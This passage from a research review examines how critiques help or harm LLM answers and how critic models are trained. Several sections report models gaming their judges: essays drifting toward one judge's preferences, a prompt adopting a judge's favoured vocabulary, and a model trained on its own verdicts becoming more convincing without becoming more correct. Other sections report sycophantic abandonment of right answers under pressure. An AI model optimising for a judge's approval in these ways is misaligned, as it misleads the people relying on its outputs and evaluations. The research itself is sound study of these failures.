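The ratio is 9.3/13.7, or 68%, for the large model and 31.6/50.8, or 62%, for the small one. In the real conversations, it is 63% for the large model and 36% for the small one. By this measure, the large model used feedback at least as well as the small one, and perhaps much better, but the small model needed it more often.

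How much a critique helps also depends on the type of revision. Restoring a missing condition to a command takes one line, and the most detailed feedback explained how to do it, but reworking the symbolism of a story takes skill that no critique can supply. Small models are likely to catch up with larger ones when the critique spells out most of the change, and to fall behind when they have to work out most of it themselves.

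Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that a model judge can miss real corrections, which is a reason to distrust some of the small effects in this field. They took the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better. It chose the corrected one only 54.6% of the time for the large refiner's planted errors. For the small refiner's, it did so about 81% of the time, probably because errors that Qwen3-8B can't find are easier for a much stronger model to see. Similar judges score WritingBench answers. If they overlook real corrections, better critiques will seem to achieve less than they do.

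#### Answering well and revising well

*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models do with and without feedback. A model made either five independent attempts at a task without feedback, or up to five attempts in a row with feedback after each failure. In both cases, it succeeded if any attempt was right.

Feedback narrowed the gap between models on one benchmark and widened it on another. On AdvancedIF, a test of complicated instructions, the gap between the best and worst of seven models shrank from 33.3 points to 6.7 when they learned which requirements they had missed. On HumanEval Pro, a coding test, the gap among four models grew from 10.8 points to 51.7 when they saw details of the tests their programs had failed. This is roughly what we would expect from the other studies, because naming a missed requirement nearly tells a model what to do, while a failed test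 shows only the symptom of a bug. With only four models, a single bad one could account for much of the larger gap, but the average difference between pairs of models also grew, by 25.4 points.

Feedback can also help models solve tasks that they can't solve through extra attempts alone. On 28 tasks that required specialist reasoning, no model solved more than about 14% in independent attempts, but Claude Opus 4.7 solved half of them with feedback. Critics that could see the grading rubric generally helped models fix far more of their failures, which is further evidence that a critic's information matters. The revising models still limited the gains at times. Some resubmitted the same answer, and others addressed every point in the feedback but broke something that had been right.

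Models vary so much in their ability to revise that choosing a refiner by how well it answers questions can lead to much worse results. Yen and colleagues simulated a developer who picks one of the four models after trying them on ten coding tasks from HumanEval Pro. When the developer chose the model that did best in five independent attempts, the average success rate on new tasks with feedback was 70.8%. Choosing the model that did best in three attempts with feedback raised that rate to 96.8%, and the trial cost about a fifth less.

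## When does a critique make an answer worse?

A critique makes an answer worse when it leads the refiner to change something that was right. A small refiner can rewrite too much even when the critique is sound. A critic can also object to good work, a refiner can act on a false objection, and a long series of revisions can drift towards one judge's particular preferences.

### False alarms

A model that criticises its own answer has only the knowledge it used to write that answer. If the answer to a maths problem is already right, any objection to the result is mistaken, and acting on it can only make the answer worse.

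Huang, Chen and colleagues found that models struggled to correct their own answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback, and sometimes did worse after trying (*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, 2023).

*CritiqueLLM* (Ke, Wen and colleagues, 2023) found something similar on a wider range of tasks. ChatGPT answered questions from AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark, and revised its answers using critiques from three critics: ChatGPT itself, GPT-4, and CritiqueLLM, the paper's own 6-billion-parameter model trained to write critiques. GPT-4 then scored the answers out of 10, using reference answers.

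| Critic | All questions | Logic | Maths | Professional knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first answer) | 6.385 | 5.318 | 6.160 | 5.824 |
| ChatGPT | 6.300 | 5.045 | 5.760 | 6.353 |
| GPT-4 | 6.545 | 4.455 | 6.200 | 6.588 |
| CritiqueLLM | 6.530 | 5.136 | 6.000 | 6.765 |

ChatGPT's critiques of its own answers lowered the scores in six of the eight categories, but the overall drop is tiny and could easily be chance. The averages imply a test of 200 questions, so ChatGPT lost 17 points in total.

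GPT-4 was the best critic overall, but its critiques lowered scores the most on logic problems. GPT-4 was also the judge, so it gave lower scores to revisions that followed its own critiques. There seem to have been only 22 logic problems, so the result is only suggestive, but it fits what Ke and colleagues found when they read CritiqueLLM's failures on reasoning tasks, where the critiques were misleading about the reasoning. Ke and colleagues didn't test revision without a critique, so some of the drop in scores may have come from making a second attempt.

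#### Newer models

These results come from older models, but newer models have the same problem. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compares people and language models on a second pass through three tasks. People improved on all three, by 17.8% on a subjective rating task and by 6.0% and 4.7% on two tasks with objective answers. Every model got worse on the rating task, with losses from 5.1% for a Mistral model to 29.2% for a Claude model. On the objective tasks, the models changed only slightly, some for the better and some for the worse. GPT-5 models showed the same pattern.

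The small changes are less discouraging than they seem. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model in the main comparison, gained only 0.6% on one of the objective tasks, but 94.8% of its first answers were already right. With so few wrong answers to fix, the repair rate has to be more than 18 times the breakage rate to keep accuracy from falling. The losses on the rating task are more serious. Perhaps asking a model to reconsider a subjective rating prompts it to change the rating without giving it a way to check whether the new one is better.

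*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, a recent benchmark covering commonsense reasoning, maths and code, is more favourable, showing that self-correction methods can improve accuracy. However, some of the methods use outside feedback or extra training, so the result doesn't directly answer Huang and colleagues.

In August 2026, Bilal and colleagues tested their refinement process with and without its self-critique step, using two models on five maths benchmarks. The critique step raised accuracy in nine of the ten comparisons and made no difference in the other. Several of these gains amount to only one or two problems, because the AIME tests have 30 problems each. But if the step had no effect, there would be only about a 1 in 256 chance that all nine differences would go the same way.

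The process votes among eight revised answers, so false alarms may still occur without changing the final answer. Bilal and colleagues plot how often single answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, without giving counts. They report that revision spoiled more answers than it repaired for some models in some rounds. Voting can hide this because spoiled answers tend to differ from one another. On one geometry problem whose answer is 28°, five of the eight attempts ended at 28° and the other three at 112°, 62° and 152°. The attempt that ended at 112° had been right after two of the earlier rounds.

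In another attempt at the same problem, the answer stayed right only because the refiner didn't follow the critique. The answer was already 28° when the critic objected to the reasoning in the second round. The reasoning did contain a mistake, but the critic described a different one and proposed the equation 124° + x + 90° = 180°, which would make the angle −34°. The refiner ignored the equation, rebuilt the solution, and got 28° again, though it treated the wrong pair of angles as equal. The paper presents this attempt as a success for self-critique, and grading against an answer key would show only that a right answer stayed right.

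### Obeying a wrong verdict

A more obedient refiner would have made that answer worse. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of obedience in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict the main product of a chemical reaction, first on worked examples from a larger model, then on its own correct answers, and finally with DPO on pairs of its right and wrong answers. After each stage, they tested it on 5,000 reactions and followed its first answer with a second message, which contained no chemistry and was the same whether the answer was right or wrong.

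The table shows results after the final stage, when 41.6% of first answers were right. The last column, in percentage points, can be calculated from that figure and the other two columns.

| Second message | Right answers lost | Wrong answers fixed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review your answer | 3.6% | 1.8% | −0.4 |
| There may be an issue | 11.7% | 3.9% | −2.6 |
| An evaluator marked it incorrect | 30.1% | 5.8% | −9.1 |
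| Your answer is incorrect | 32.3% | 6.4% | −9.7 |
| Your answer is correct | 2.6% | 1.7% | −0.1 |
| None (a new attempt from scratch) | 25.1% | 17.4% | −0.3 |

Across the three stages, telling the model flatly that its answer was incorrect led it to abandon 22 to 32% of its right answers and fix about 6% of its wrong ones. Accuracy fell by 4.4, 4.7 and 9.7 points, respectively. To break even, the share of wrong answers fixed had to be 0.40, 0.64 and 0.71 times the share of right answers abandoned, but it was only 0.20, 0.28 and 0.20 times. The message would have helped the final version of the model only if fewer than about 17% of its first answers had been right.

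When the model changed its answer after such a message, it rarely found a better one, though changing wasn't unreasonable in itself, since people who call an answer wrong often have a reason. Starting again without its old answer in view would have fixed nearly three times as many errors, but it would also have lost a quarter of the model's right answers. Jiang and colleagues sent their short message, "The answer is wrong!", only after wrong answers, so their experiment couldn't show whether it would make a model abandon right ones.

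None of the messages helped compared with leaving the first answer alone. Aneesh and colleagues say that only the message that the answer was correct helped, which is true compared with the neutral request to review, but that request did slight harm.

This model may be more easily swayed than most. It is small, its training covered a single task, and only 11% of the worked examples it learned from contained a phrase such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". In the second turn it had only its final answer, without the reasoning behind it, so it had little to check the verdict against. Aneesh and colleagues trained a far more accurate version with 27 billion parameters, but they didn't test how it responds to feedback. They trained each version only once, so the jump in obedience after DPO might not happen in another run.

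#### The cost of resistance

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) shows that training models to stand by their right answers can also make them ignore sound evidence. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with what a user says or wants to hear, even when the user is wrong.

They tested four open models on factual questions, fact-checking and maths. To measure unsupported yielding, they replied to a model's right answer by suggesting a wrong one and asking whether the model was sure. To measure rational updating, they replied to a wrong answer with a reference note containing evidence for the right one. They also presented the same note as the user's own opinion. The table gives the averages before any extra training.

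| Model | Right answers abandoned under pressure | Wrong answers corrected with evidence | Corrected when the evidence is the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Both Llama models abandoned right answers when pressured without evidence more often than they corrected wrong ones when given evidence. All four models also used the same evidence less when it seemed to come from the user. How well a critique works may therefore depend partly on who appears to have written it.

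Ma and colleagues then used DPO to teach each model to keep its right answers under pressure. With the Llama and Gemma models, the training reduced yielding in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, but in 9 of them it also reduced updating on at least one of the two measures. The worst case was Llama-3.1-8B on a fact-checking dataset, where yielding fell by 32.9 points and updating by 53.7. The model seems to have learned to keep its answer whether or not it was right.

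The count of nine makes the trade-off look more severe than it is, because it includes some small losses, one of them only 1.2 points on one measure. Resistance also doesn't always reduce open-mindedness. On a set of questions about obscure people and things, Llama-3.1-8B improved in both respects, yielding 41.9 points less and updating about 10 points more. With Qwen3-8B, which yielded least to begin with, the training increased yielding on all four datasets.

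Training for both goals together reduced yielding and improved at least one measure of updating in only 10 of 16 tests. Ma and colleagues suggest this may be because many of the same parts of the network are active in both behaviours. If a model has something like a general tendency to change its answers, training that reduces this tendency will make the model less responsive to good reasons as well as bad ones.

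#### Damage from full critiques

*CriticGen* tested full critiques, unlike these messages. Each model scored an answer against a specific criterion, explained the score, suggested a change and made it. The weakest model, Mistral-7B, made 27% of answers worse. Qwen2.5-7B made 10.8% worse before training and 7% after it, as the CriticGen model. Qwen2.5-32B made 4.3% worse without special training, so using a larger model might also limit the damage.

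These shares probably understate the harm. GPT-5 judged each revision only on the criterion it was supposed to improve, so a revision that made an explanation clearer but introduced a wrong number could count as an improvement if the criterion was clarity. The developers also made sure the first answers covered the full range of quality, including very poor ones that are hard to make worse. In everyday use, more first answers are good, so there would be more answers that a revision could make worse.

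### Many rounds with one judge

Even when each critique seems reasonable, an answer can get worse over many rounds. In a 2024 experiment by Pan and colleagues, GPT-3.5 revised college application essays to improve the scores given by a second copy of itself. Those scores rose well above the scores from human raters. The researchers hired 23 native English speakers with a background in the humanities as raters, had three of them score each draft, and never showed anyone two drafts from the same series of revisions.

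The human raters and the model agreed on only one part of the rubric, grammar and punctuation, where both saw steady improvement. The human scores for depth, detail and style stopped rising after the first revision or fell in the later ones.

One published example shows how a critique can make an answer worse. A student wrote about leading a school choral speaking team and feeling "a shadow enveloping me" when hardly anyone came to practice. The first revision replaced this with an overwhelming sense of disappointment and reworded much of the rest. The judge raised the score for detail from 5 to 8, although the essay had lost one of its few images. Its feedback then was that the essay needed more reflection on the broader implications. The student had ended with a joke about reaching the top three. The next revision followed the joke with two sentences on the importance of trust and inspiring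 others, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9.

In the next round, the model returned the essay unchanged, but the judge cut its scores for detail from 9 to 7 and for depth from 9 to 8. So the scores the model was trying to raise could move by as much as two points with no change to the text.

Pan and colleagues suspected that the two copies were misreading the rubric in the same way because they shared a conversation history. To test this, they let each copy see either one or three earlier rounds. The gap between the judge and the human raters was clear when both copies saw the same number of rounds, but was no longer statistically significant when they saw different numbers. With only 23 essays in each condition, the test could have missed a smaller gap. But the result suggests giving the judge and the writer different views of the conversation as a simple precaution.

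With GPT-4 in both roles, the judge still gave higher scores than people did, but the human scores rose in the later rounds. A judge can therefore inflate scores without making the essays worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a judge that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no harm. The harm comes when a judge overrates some features, such as a tidy moral at the end, and each revision adds more of them.

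#### Later evidence

Later work has found the same pattern in other settings, though not by repeating the essay experiment. Wahi describes an automatic revision to a working product's prompt for identifying and explaining defects. The revised prompt used vocabulary the judge favoured, and the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. A flaw like this can do more damage in a prompt than in an essay because it affects every later answer.

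*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tests what happens when a model is trained using its own verdicts as the reward. Gemma-3-12B solved grade-school maths problems and judged its own solutions. After one round of training, the share of solutions it judged correct rose from 65% to between 81% and 86% in three of five runs. The share that were actually correct stayed at 23 to 25%. In the other two runs, the share it judged correct fell slightly.

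An outside judge gave less protection here than in the essay experiment, where a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 stayed close to the human scores. The researchers checked three runs with a different model, Qwen3-4B, and in two of them the share of wrong solutions it accepted rose from about 35% to more than 60%. The solutions had become more convincing to both models. When Qwen3-4B solved each problem without first seeing the solution it was checking, the share of wrong solutions it accepted stayed at about 0.5%.

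Repeated revision can also make answers worse when the model isn't trying to satisfy a judge. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) tested 12-turn conversations on ideas, code and maths, and checked the code with unit tests. Ideas and code improved early on. After the first few turns, vague requests to improve often brought no further gains or made correct work incorrect. Requests that named a quality, such as speed or novelty, reliably changed it. In maths, later turns helped when the prompts asked the model to elaborate. So developers should probably stop asking for revisions when they have nothing specific left to request.

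### When the odds favour revision

A revision can only help if the answer has a fault, which the critic has to judge for itself. The chemistry results give an idea of how reliable it needs to be. Suppose that the model revises only the answers a critic flags, and reacts as it did to the message that its answer was incorrect. Accuracy then rises only if

share of wrong answers flagged / share of right answers flagged > (a × b′) / ((1 − a) × r′)

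where a is the share of first answers that are right, b′ is the share of flagged right answers that the model spoils, and r′ is the share of flagged wrong answers that it fixes.

For the final version of the chemistry model, the right-hand side is 3.6. A critic that flags 90% of wrong answers could flag up to 25% of right ones before it did more harm than good. If 80% of the first answers had been right, the right-hand side would be about 20, and the same critic could flag no more than 4.5% of right answers. Few critics that rely only on the model's own knowledge are that accurate.

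Information that the generator lacked helps in two ways. A critic that has run the code or solved the problem independently is less likely to object to a right answer, and it can give the refiner specific information for fixing a wrong one. With Ma and colleagues' reference notes, models corrected 54 to 64% of their wrong answers, while the bare verdict in the chemistry study led to corrections in only about 6% of cases. The tasks were very different, and some of the notes nearly gave the answer away, though bringing the refiner closer to the answer is much of what makes a critique useful.

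The other way to improve the odds is to use a refiner that can reject bad advice. If the chemistry model had abandoned only 4% of its right answers after being wrongly told they were incorrect, about the same share as after a neutral request to review them, the threshold at 80% accuracy would fall from 20 to 2.5. The same critic could then wrongly flag up to 36% of right answers without lowering accuracy. But this assumes that the model would still fix as many of its errors, and Ma and colleagues' results suggest that a model trained to resist criticism often wouldn't.

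## What should a critic be trained to do?

If a critic objects to right answers or gives advice too vague to use, a developer can train it to do better. Training needs a reward for each critique, and choosing the reward means deciding what a good critique is. Researchers have rewarded critics for reaching the right verdict, for writing critiques that a judge likes, for improving the revision, and for several of these at once. The results help test the 2024 claim that better critiques lead to better revisions. If the claim is true, rewarding a critic only for the quality of its critiques should help a refiner about as much as rewarding it for improving the revisions.

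### Rewarding the right verdict

When a problem has a known answer, a program can check whether a critic was right to accept or reject a solution. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) began with supervised fine-tuning. They had a 32-billion-parameter model criticise solutions to maths problems and kept about 10,000 critiques that reached the right verdict. They then trained two 14-billion-parameter models to imitate these critiques: Qwen2.5-14B, and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 that reasons at length before answering. Each critic judged solutions written by the model it was trained from, and that model revised the ones the critic rejected.

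On the 2025 AIME competition, training raised the Qwen critic's accuracy at judging solutions from 51.8% to 80.6%. But only 15.0% of the solutions were correct after revision, compared with 14.4% before.

The 80.6% is less impressive than it sounds because about 86% of the solutions were wrong. Unless the researchers balanced the test, a critic that rejected every solution would have scored higher. The R1 model solved about half the problems, so its critic's 78.9% reflects real skill at judging. Even so, revision raised that model's score only from 49.2% to 51.4%. With the untrained R1 critic, which judged 71.5% of solutions correctly, the score after revision was 52.1% in one of the paper's tables and 50.0% in another.

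Tang and colleagues found that the trained critics often reached the right verdict through poor reasoning, or located an error without explaining how to correct it. Checking the critics' verdicts can't catch either fault.

Their remedy was reinforcement learning with two rewards. The critic earns 1 point for a correct verdict. If it correctly rejects a solution, the refiner makes eight revisions, and the critic also earns the fraction that are correct. A correct rejection that leads to two correct revisions earns 1.25, while rejecting a correct solution earns nothing, even if the refiner ignores the critique. Generating revisions takes a lot of compute, so the researchers used only the verdict reward for the first 600 training steps and both rewards for the last 300.

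The table shows the percentage of right answers after revision with the Qwen critic at each stage. The last two rows are alternative ways of continuing from the row above them.

| Critic's training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critique or revision | 14.4 | 13.7 | 45.8 |
| Supervised | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 |
| Then rewarded for verdicts | 18.5 | 19.1 | 51.4 |
| Continued with verdicts only | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
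| Continued with verdicts and revisions | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |

Training on verdicts alone produced most of the improvement, including 5.2 of the 6.8 points gained on AIME 2025. The revision reward added the other 1.6 points, and about as much on the other two benchmarks. For the R1 critic, the revision reward added 1.2 points on AIME 2025 and nothing on the others.

Correct verdicts were therefore a better training target than the supervised results suggested, and imitating critiques was a poor way to teach them. A critic can copy how a critique looks without checking the solution, and the supervised Qwen critic wrote fewer than 500 tokens on average. During reinforcement learning, its critiques grew to about 3,500 tokens, probably because judging reliably required working through the problem. The final critic was also much better at locating errors than the untrained Qwen model, scoring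 68.0 compared with 49.7 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution. It improved even though it was never told during training which steps were wrong.

A critic that has worked through the problem can also reveal the answer in its critique. Tang and colleagues screened the supervised examples for leaked solutions, but a revision that copies the critic's answer still earns the revision reward, so some of the last 1.6 points may come from copying.

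### Rewarding the revision

Most writing tasks have no correct verdict to check a critique against, so Yu and colleagues reward a critic for critique utility, the chance that a judge prefers the revision to the original answer. They collected 8,000 answers by four Llama models to prompts in dialogue, summarisation, question answering, maths and code. The critic wrote four critiques of each answer, and the model that had written the answer made five revisions from each critique. Training one critic therefore took 160,000 revisions, each judged twice by Qwen2.5-72B.

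The training then shifts the critic towards the critiques with higher utility. For each critique c, it aims for

log(p_new(c) / p_old(c)) = CU(c)/β − log Z

Here p_old(c) and p_new(c) are the probabilities that the critic writes critique c before and after training, and CU(c) is the critique's utility. A smaller β allows larger changes in probability. Z is the average of e^(CU/β) over the four critiques, so the target for each critique depends on how its utility compares with the others'.

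Suppose the four critiques have utilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and β is 0.5. The training then aims to make them 1.65, 1.11, 0.74 and 0.5 times as likely as before, respectively. DPO would use only which of two critiques was better, whereas this method also uses how much better it was.

For comparison, Yu and colleagues used DPO to train the same critics on a judge's preferences between critiques. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared the four critiques of each answer in two pairs, without considering any revisions. They then tested every critic on 2,500 new prompts, with GPT-4 judging the revisions. In the table, 50 would mean the revisions were no better than the first answers.

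| Critic | Untrained | Trained on preferred critiques | Trained on utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 70.8 | 72.3 | 81.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.8 | 72.9 | 84.3 |
| Auto-J-13B | 69.7 | 74.2 | 78.8 |
| UltraCM-13B | 63.6 | 73.8 | 78.8 |

Training on utility raised the scores by 10.3 points on average, and training on preferred critiques raised them by 2.7. After training on preferred critiques, all five critics ended between 72.3 and 74.2, close to the 72.6 the refiners scored without any critique. This training raised the weak critics to about that level and lowered the best one, Llama-3-8B, to it. After training on utility, Llama-3-8B beat an untrained critic with 70 billion parameters, which scored 82.2.

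The human ratings in the same study also showed that critiques people prefer don't guarantee better revisions.

The comparison somewhat favors the utility method, which had 40 judgements to learn from for each answer, while the preference method had two. The algorithms also differ. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the amount of information rather than the choice of target. But more data probably would not have made critique preferences a good target, because training on them made the best critic worse.

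The gains from training critics for utility don't seem to depend on one judge, since different models judged the training and the test. Yu and colleagues also report that the utility-trained critics led to more correct answers than the other critics on ten benchmarks in question answering, maths and code. But quality improved less than the utility scores suggest. GPT-4 rated the revisions made with the Llama-3-8B critic 6.33 out of 10 before training and 6.62 after.

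### Better advice, poor judgement

Yu and colleagues had the refiner revise every answer, which makes sense when most answers can be improved. In maths, many first answers are already right, and a good critic has to leave them alone. *Critique-RL* shows that a critic may not learn to do this if its reward depends only on the revised answer.

The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter critic on grade-school maths with three such rewards:

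- The accuracy reward is 1 if the revised answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- The improvement reward is 1 for a correction, −1 for a right answer spoiled and 0 for no change.
- The correction reward is 1 for a correction, 0.2 for a right answer that stays right and 0 for any wrong final answer.

With either the accuracy or the improvement reward, the critic became too cautious. The refiner changed fewer right answers to wrong ones but didn't correct many more wrong answers. For any given first answer, these two rewards differ only by a constant and so rank its critiques identically, which likely explains why they had the same effect. With the correction reward, the critic became too aggressive. The refiner corrected more wrong answers, but the critic did little to stop it from making right ones wrong.

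A simple model shows why. Let p be the chance that the first answer is right, as far as the critic can tell. As before, r′ is the share of flagged wrong answers that the refiner fixes and b′ the share of flagged right answers that it spoils. If the refiner leaves approved answers alone, objecting earns more than approving under the accuracy reward when

(1 − p) × r′ > p × b′

Under the correction reward, spoiling a right answer costs only 0.2, so the condition becomes

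(1 − p) × r′ > 0.2 × p × b′

Suppose the critic is 70% sure that an answer is right, r′ is 0.2, and b′ is 0.3. The left side is 0.06 for both rewards. The right side is 0.21 for the accuracy reward, so the critic should approve, but 0.042 for the correction reward, so it should object. Objecting to answers like this one would lower their accuracy by 15 percentage points.

The accuracy reward at least favours the right decision, given the critic's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but it doesn't improve that ability. With all three rewards, the critic got better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones and worse at recognising the other kind. When a critic can't tell them apart, approving nearly everything or objecting to nearly everything may be the best it can do. The revised answer is poor evidence of whether the critic's verdict was correct, since a right answer may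 survive a false objection and a wrong one may stay wrong after a sound critique.

*Critique-RL* fixes this by training the critic in two stages. The first stage rewards only correct verdicts. The second also rewards correct revisions, and penalises the critic for drifting too far from where it was at the end of the first stage. The penalty and the continued verdict reward keep the critic's verdicts from becoming less accurate as its advice improves.

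With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method gained 9.02% on the three maths benchmarks whose training problems it had used and 5.70% on two others. In another test, on the harder MATH problems, a 3-billion-parameter critic reached the right verdict 82.8% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the best of four other training methods. After revision, 48.6% of answers were right, compared with 46.1% for the best alternative. The lead shrank from 13.5 points in judging to 2.5 points in the final answers because the refiner still has to correct the errors that the critic catches. The researchers also found that revising with the critic was a better use of computation than sampling two or three times as many answers without one.

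Tang and colleagues trained in the same order, verdicts first and revisions later, though mainly to save computation. As a safeguard, the critic receives the revision reward only if it rightly rejected the solution, so it gets no credit for a lucky revision after a wrong verdict.

### Rewarding the whole chain

On writing tasks, Kim and colleagues needed another way to separate good advice from lucky revisions, so they used TAIScore as the reward. A critique gets the highest reward when an LLM judge finds that it named a real weakness, that the refiner followed it, and that the revision improved on that point.

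They also trained critics on two simpler rewards. For the quality reward, the judge rates the critique without seeing the revision, using six criteria that include being specific and concentrating on the most important faults. For the outcome reward, the judge compares the revision with the first answer without seeing the critique, and gives 1 if the revision is better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it is worse.

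All the critics started as Qwen3-8B and trained with the same refiner, another copy of Qwen3-8B. The algorithm was group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which compares several outputs for the same input. Here the critic wrote four critiques of one answer, the refiner made a revision from each, and the judge scored them. Each critique's advantage is

A = (its reward − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation

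and the training makes critiques with a positive advantage more likely. If the four scores are 8, 6, 6 and 4, the advantages are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The question, the first answer and the refiner are the same within each group, as in the ideal experiment, so an easy question can't earn a critique extra credit.

The researchers then had the trained critics and an untrained critic with 120 billion parameters critique the same answers to writing tasks. The table shows how much the revisions gained on a 100-point scale. The last column subtracts the 0.97 points the refiner gained with no critique.

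| Critic | Gain from revising | Gain beyond no critique |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 120B | 1.49 | 0.52 |
| Trained on critique quality, 8B | 1.90 | 0.93 |
| Trained on outcomes, 8B | 2.11 | 1.14 |
| Trained on TAIScore, 8B | 2.78 | 1.81 |

This is the most direct evidence on whether standalone quality is a good target. A critic trained without regard to revisions still helped the refiner more than a critic fifteen times its size did, but only about half as much as the TAIScore critic did. The outcome reward beat the quality reward by 0.21 points, which is too small a difference to rank them with confidence.

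TAIScore's lead over the outcome reward is clearer, but it has two possible explanations. Kim and colleagues believe TAIScore works better because it credits a critique only with the improvement it caused. The other possible explanation is that TAIScore is a finer measure. The outcome reward has only three values, so if all four revisions beat the first answer, all four critiques get the same reward and the critic learns nothing. TAIScore can still separate them on its ten-point scale. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging ten judgements per critique, and a similar average might have narrowed the gap here.

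The comparison also lacks an untrained 8B critic, so it ranks the rewards without showing how much each one improved the critic.

### Fitting the critic to the refiner

When a critic's reward depends on revisions, training fits the critic to the refiner that writes them. To test how much this matters, Kim and colleagues trained three critics from the same starting point, each with a different refiner. For each critic, they had Qwen3-8B revise its first answers using the critic's advice, trained Qwen3-8B on the revisions that a judge preferred to those answers, and measured the quality of its new first answers. The scores therefore reflect how useful each critic is as a source of training data rather than its immediate effect on a revision.

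Qwen3-8B started at 72.33 and reached 75.96 with the critic trained for it, 75.08 with the critic trained for the smaller Qwen3-4B, and 74.62 with the one trained for Llama-3.2-3B. The mismatched critics still produced 76% and 63% of the gain, so most of what a critic learns with one refiner is useful to another. But the loss from the mismatch was large enough to matter, since the same procedure reached 75.41 with the untrained 120B critic, better than with either mismatched critic.

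Besides fit, this pattern could arise because smaller refiners may be worse for training critics in general. They often fail to carry out good advice, which makes the critic's reward noisier. To rule this out, the researchers would have to show that the critic trained for Qwen3-4B is also the best one for Qwen3-4B, but they tested only one target.

#### Training both together

If a critic has to fit its refiner, it may stop fitting when the refiner improves. Kim and colleagues therefore alternated between training the two. In each of three rounds, they trained the critic on 2,000 prompts with the current refiner, then trained the refiner on 2,000 of its improved answers. In total, they used as much training data as when they trained each model once.

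The score on writing tasks rose from 75.96 to 76.72, and scores on other tests of writing and research reports also rose slightly. Human judges saw a larger difference. Three students compared answers to 50 prompts, and the majority preferred the model from the alternating method on 36 prompts and the other model on 5.

Updating the critic may not explain all of the improvement. The alternating method also trained the refiner three times, each time on revisions of its latest answers, which could help even if the critic never changed. A fair test would repeat the three rounds but stop updating the critic after the first.

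In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) come closer to this test with a method called ECHO. They trained agents to shop on a simulated website, do household chores in a text-based world, run simulated science experiments and answer questions by searching. After each attempt, the critic read what the agent had done and its official score, then wrote eight separate critiques. The agent made a new attempt with each critique, and the researchers updated both models after every batch.

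They gave the critic more credit for improvements close to a perfect score, which are harder to achieve. If s₀ is the score before the critique and s₁ the score after it, on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is

ln((1.1 − s₀) / (1.1 − s₁))

An improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 earns a reward of 0.29, while one from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05. On the two tasks where the researchers tried using the plain difference in scores as the reward, the agents did worse.

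A 4-billion-parameter agent trained with ECHO averaged 77.85 across the four environments, compared with 70.57 for one trained with GRPO on scores alone. When the researchers froze the critic, the average was 69.5, slightly worse than with no critic. Results were similar for a 7-billion-parameter agent, which averaged 79.0 with ECHO, 74.1 with GRPO and 73.0 with the frozen critic.

They conclude that a frozen critic becomes less useful as the agent's mistakes change. Their data do show such a change. Early in training, 62% of the critiques for the shopping task gave only general guidance, and by the end 42% identified a precise error. But the frozen critic was apparently a model that had never been trained as a critic, so it may have been unhelpful from the start. Freezing a critic halfway through training would test whether a trained critic also becomes less useful as the agent changes.

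The critiques themselves were useful. Late in training, a new attempt at the shopping task scored 7.54 points higher than the original when the agent had a critique and 0.23 points higher without one. The gain from critiques is much larger here than on writing tasks, partly because the critic could see the official score and the agent had trained to follow the critic's advice.

### How far standalone quality can go

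The weak results from Yu and colleagues' preferred critiques may reflect how quality was measured more than a problem with standalone quality in general. A judge asked which of two critiques is better can easily reward whichever looks more thorough. The EnGRICH critic, which writes a critique of two answers and then chooses between them, had a more exact target.

To build that target, Li and colleagues used 12,000 comparisons with human critiques and 48,000 with only a record of the better answer. One helper model learned from the human critiques to list up to five points that a good critique of a given pair should make. Another helper marked each point as covered, missing or wrong. If m points are covered, u are missing and e are wrong,

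F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

The critic received a reward of 0 for choosing the worse answer and 1 + 0.5 × F1 for choosing the better one. If a critique covers three points, misses one and gets one wrong, F1 is 6/9 and the reward for choosing the better answer is 1.33. The quality of the critique therefore affects the reward only when the critic chooses the better answer.

When a 12-billion-parameter critic was trained with a reward for key points, 17.1% of its right choices rested on an unreliable critique, meaning one that disagreed with the human critic's main arguments. Without that reward, the figure was 25.8%. Across seven benchmarks, the rewarded critic also picked the better answer 70.3% of the time, compared with 67.4% for a critic trained only on its choices. For 4-billion-parameter critics, the figures were 69.2% and 65.9%.

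Better choices are useful even without revision, because a developer can use them as rewards. When Li and colleagues trained another model this way, its score on IFEval, the instruction-following test, rose from 84.8% to 87.1%, while models trained on the choices of three rival critics fell slightly below their starting scores. The training used the critics' choices but not their critiques, so the result does not show how well the critiques guide revision.

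Revision improved answers more with EnGRICH than with the other critics, which is better evidence on that point. But each critic first chose which two of eight candidate answers the editing model would combine or correct using the critique, so some of EnGRICH's advantage probably came from giving the editor better answers to start with.

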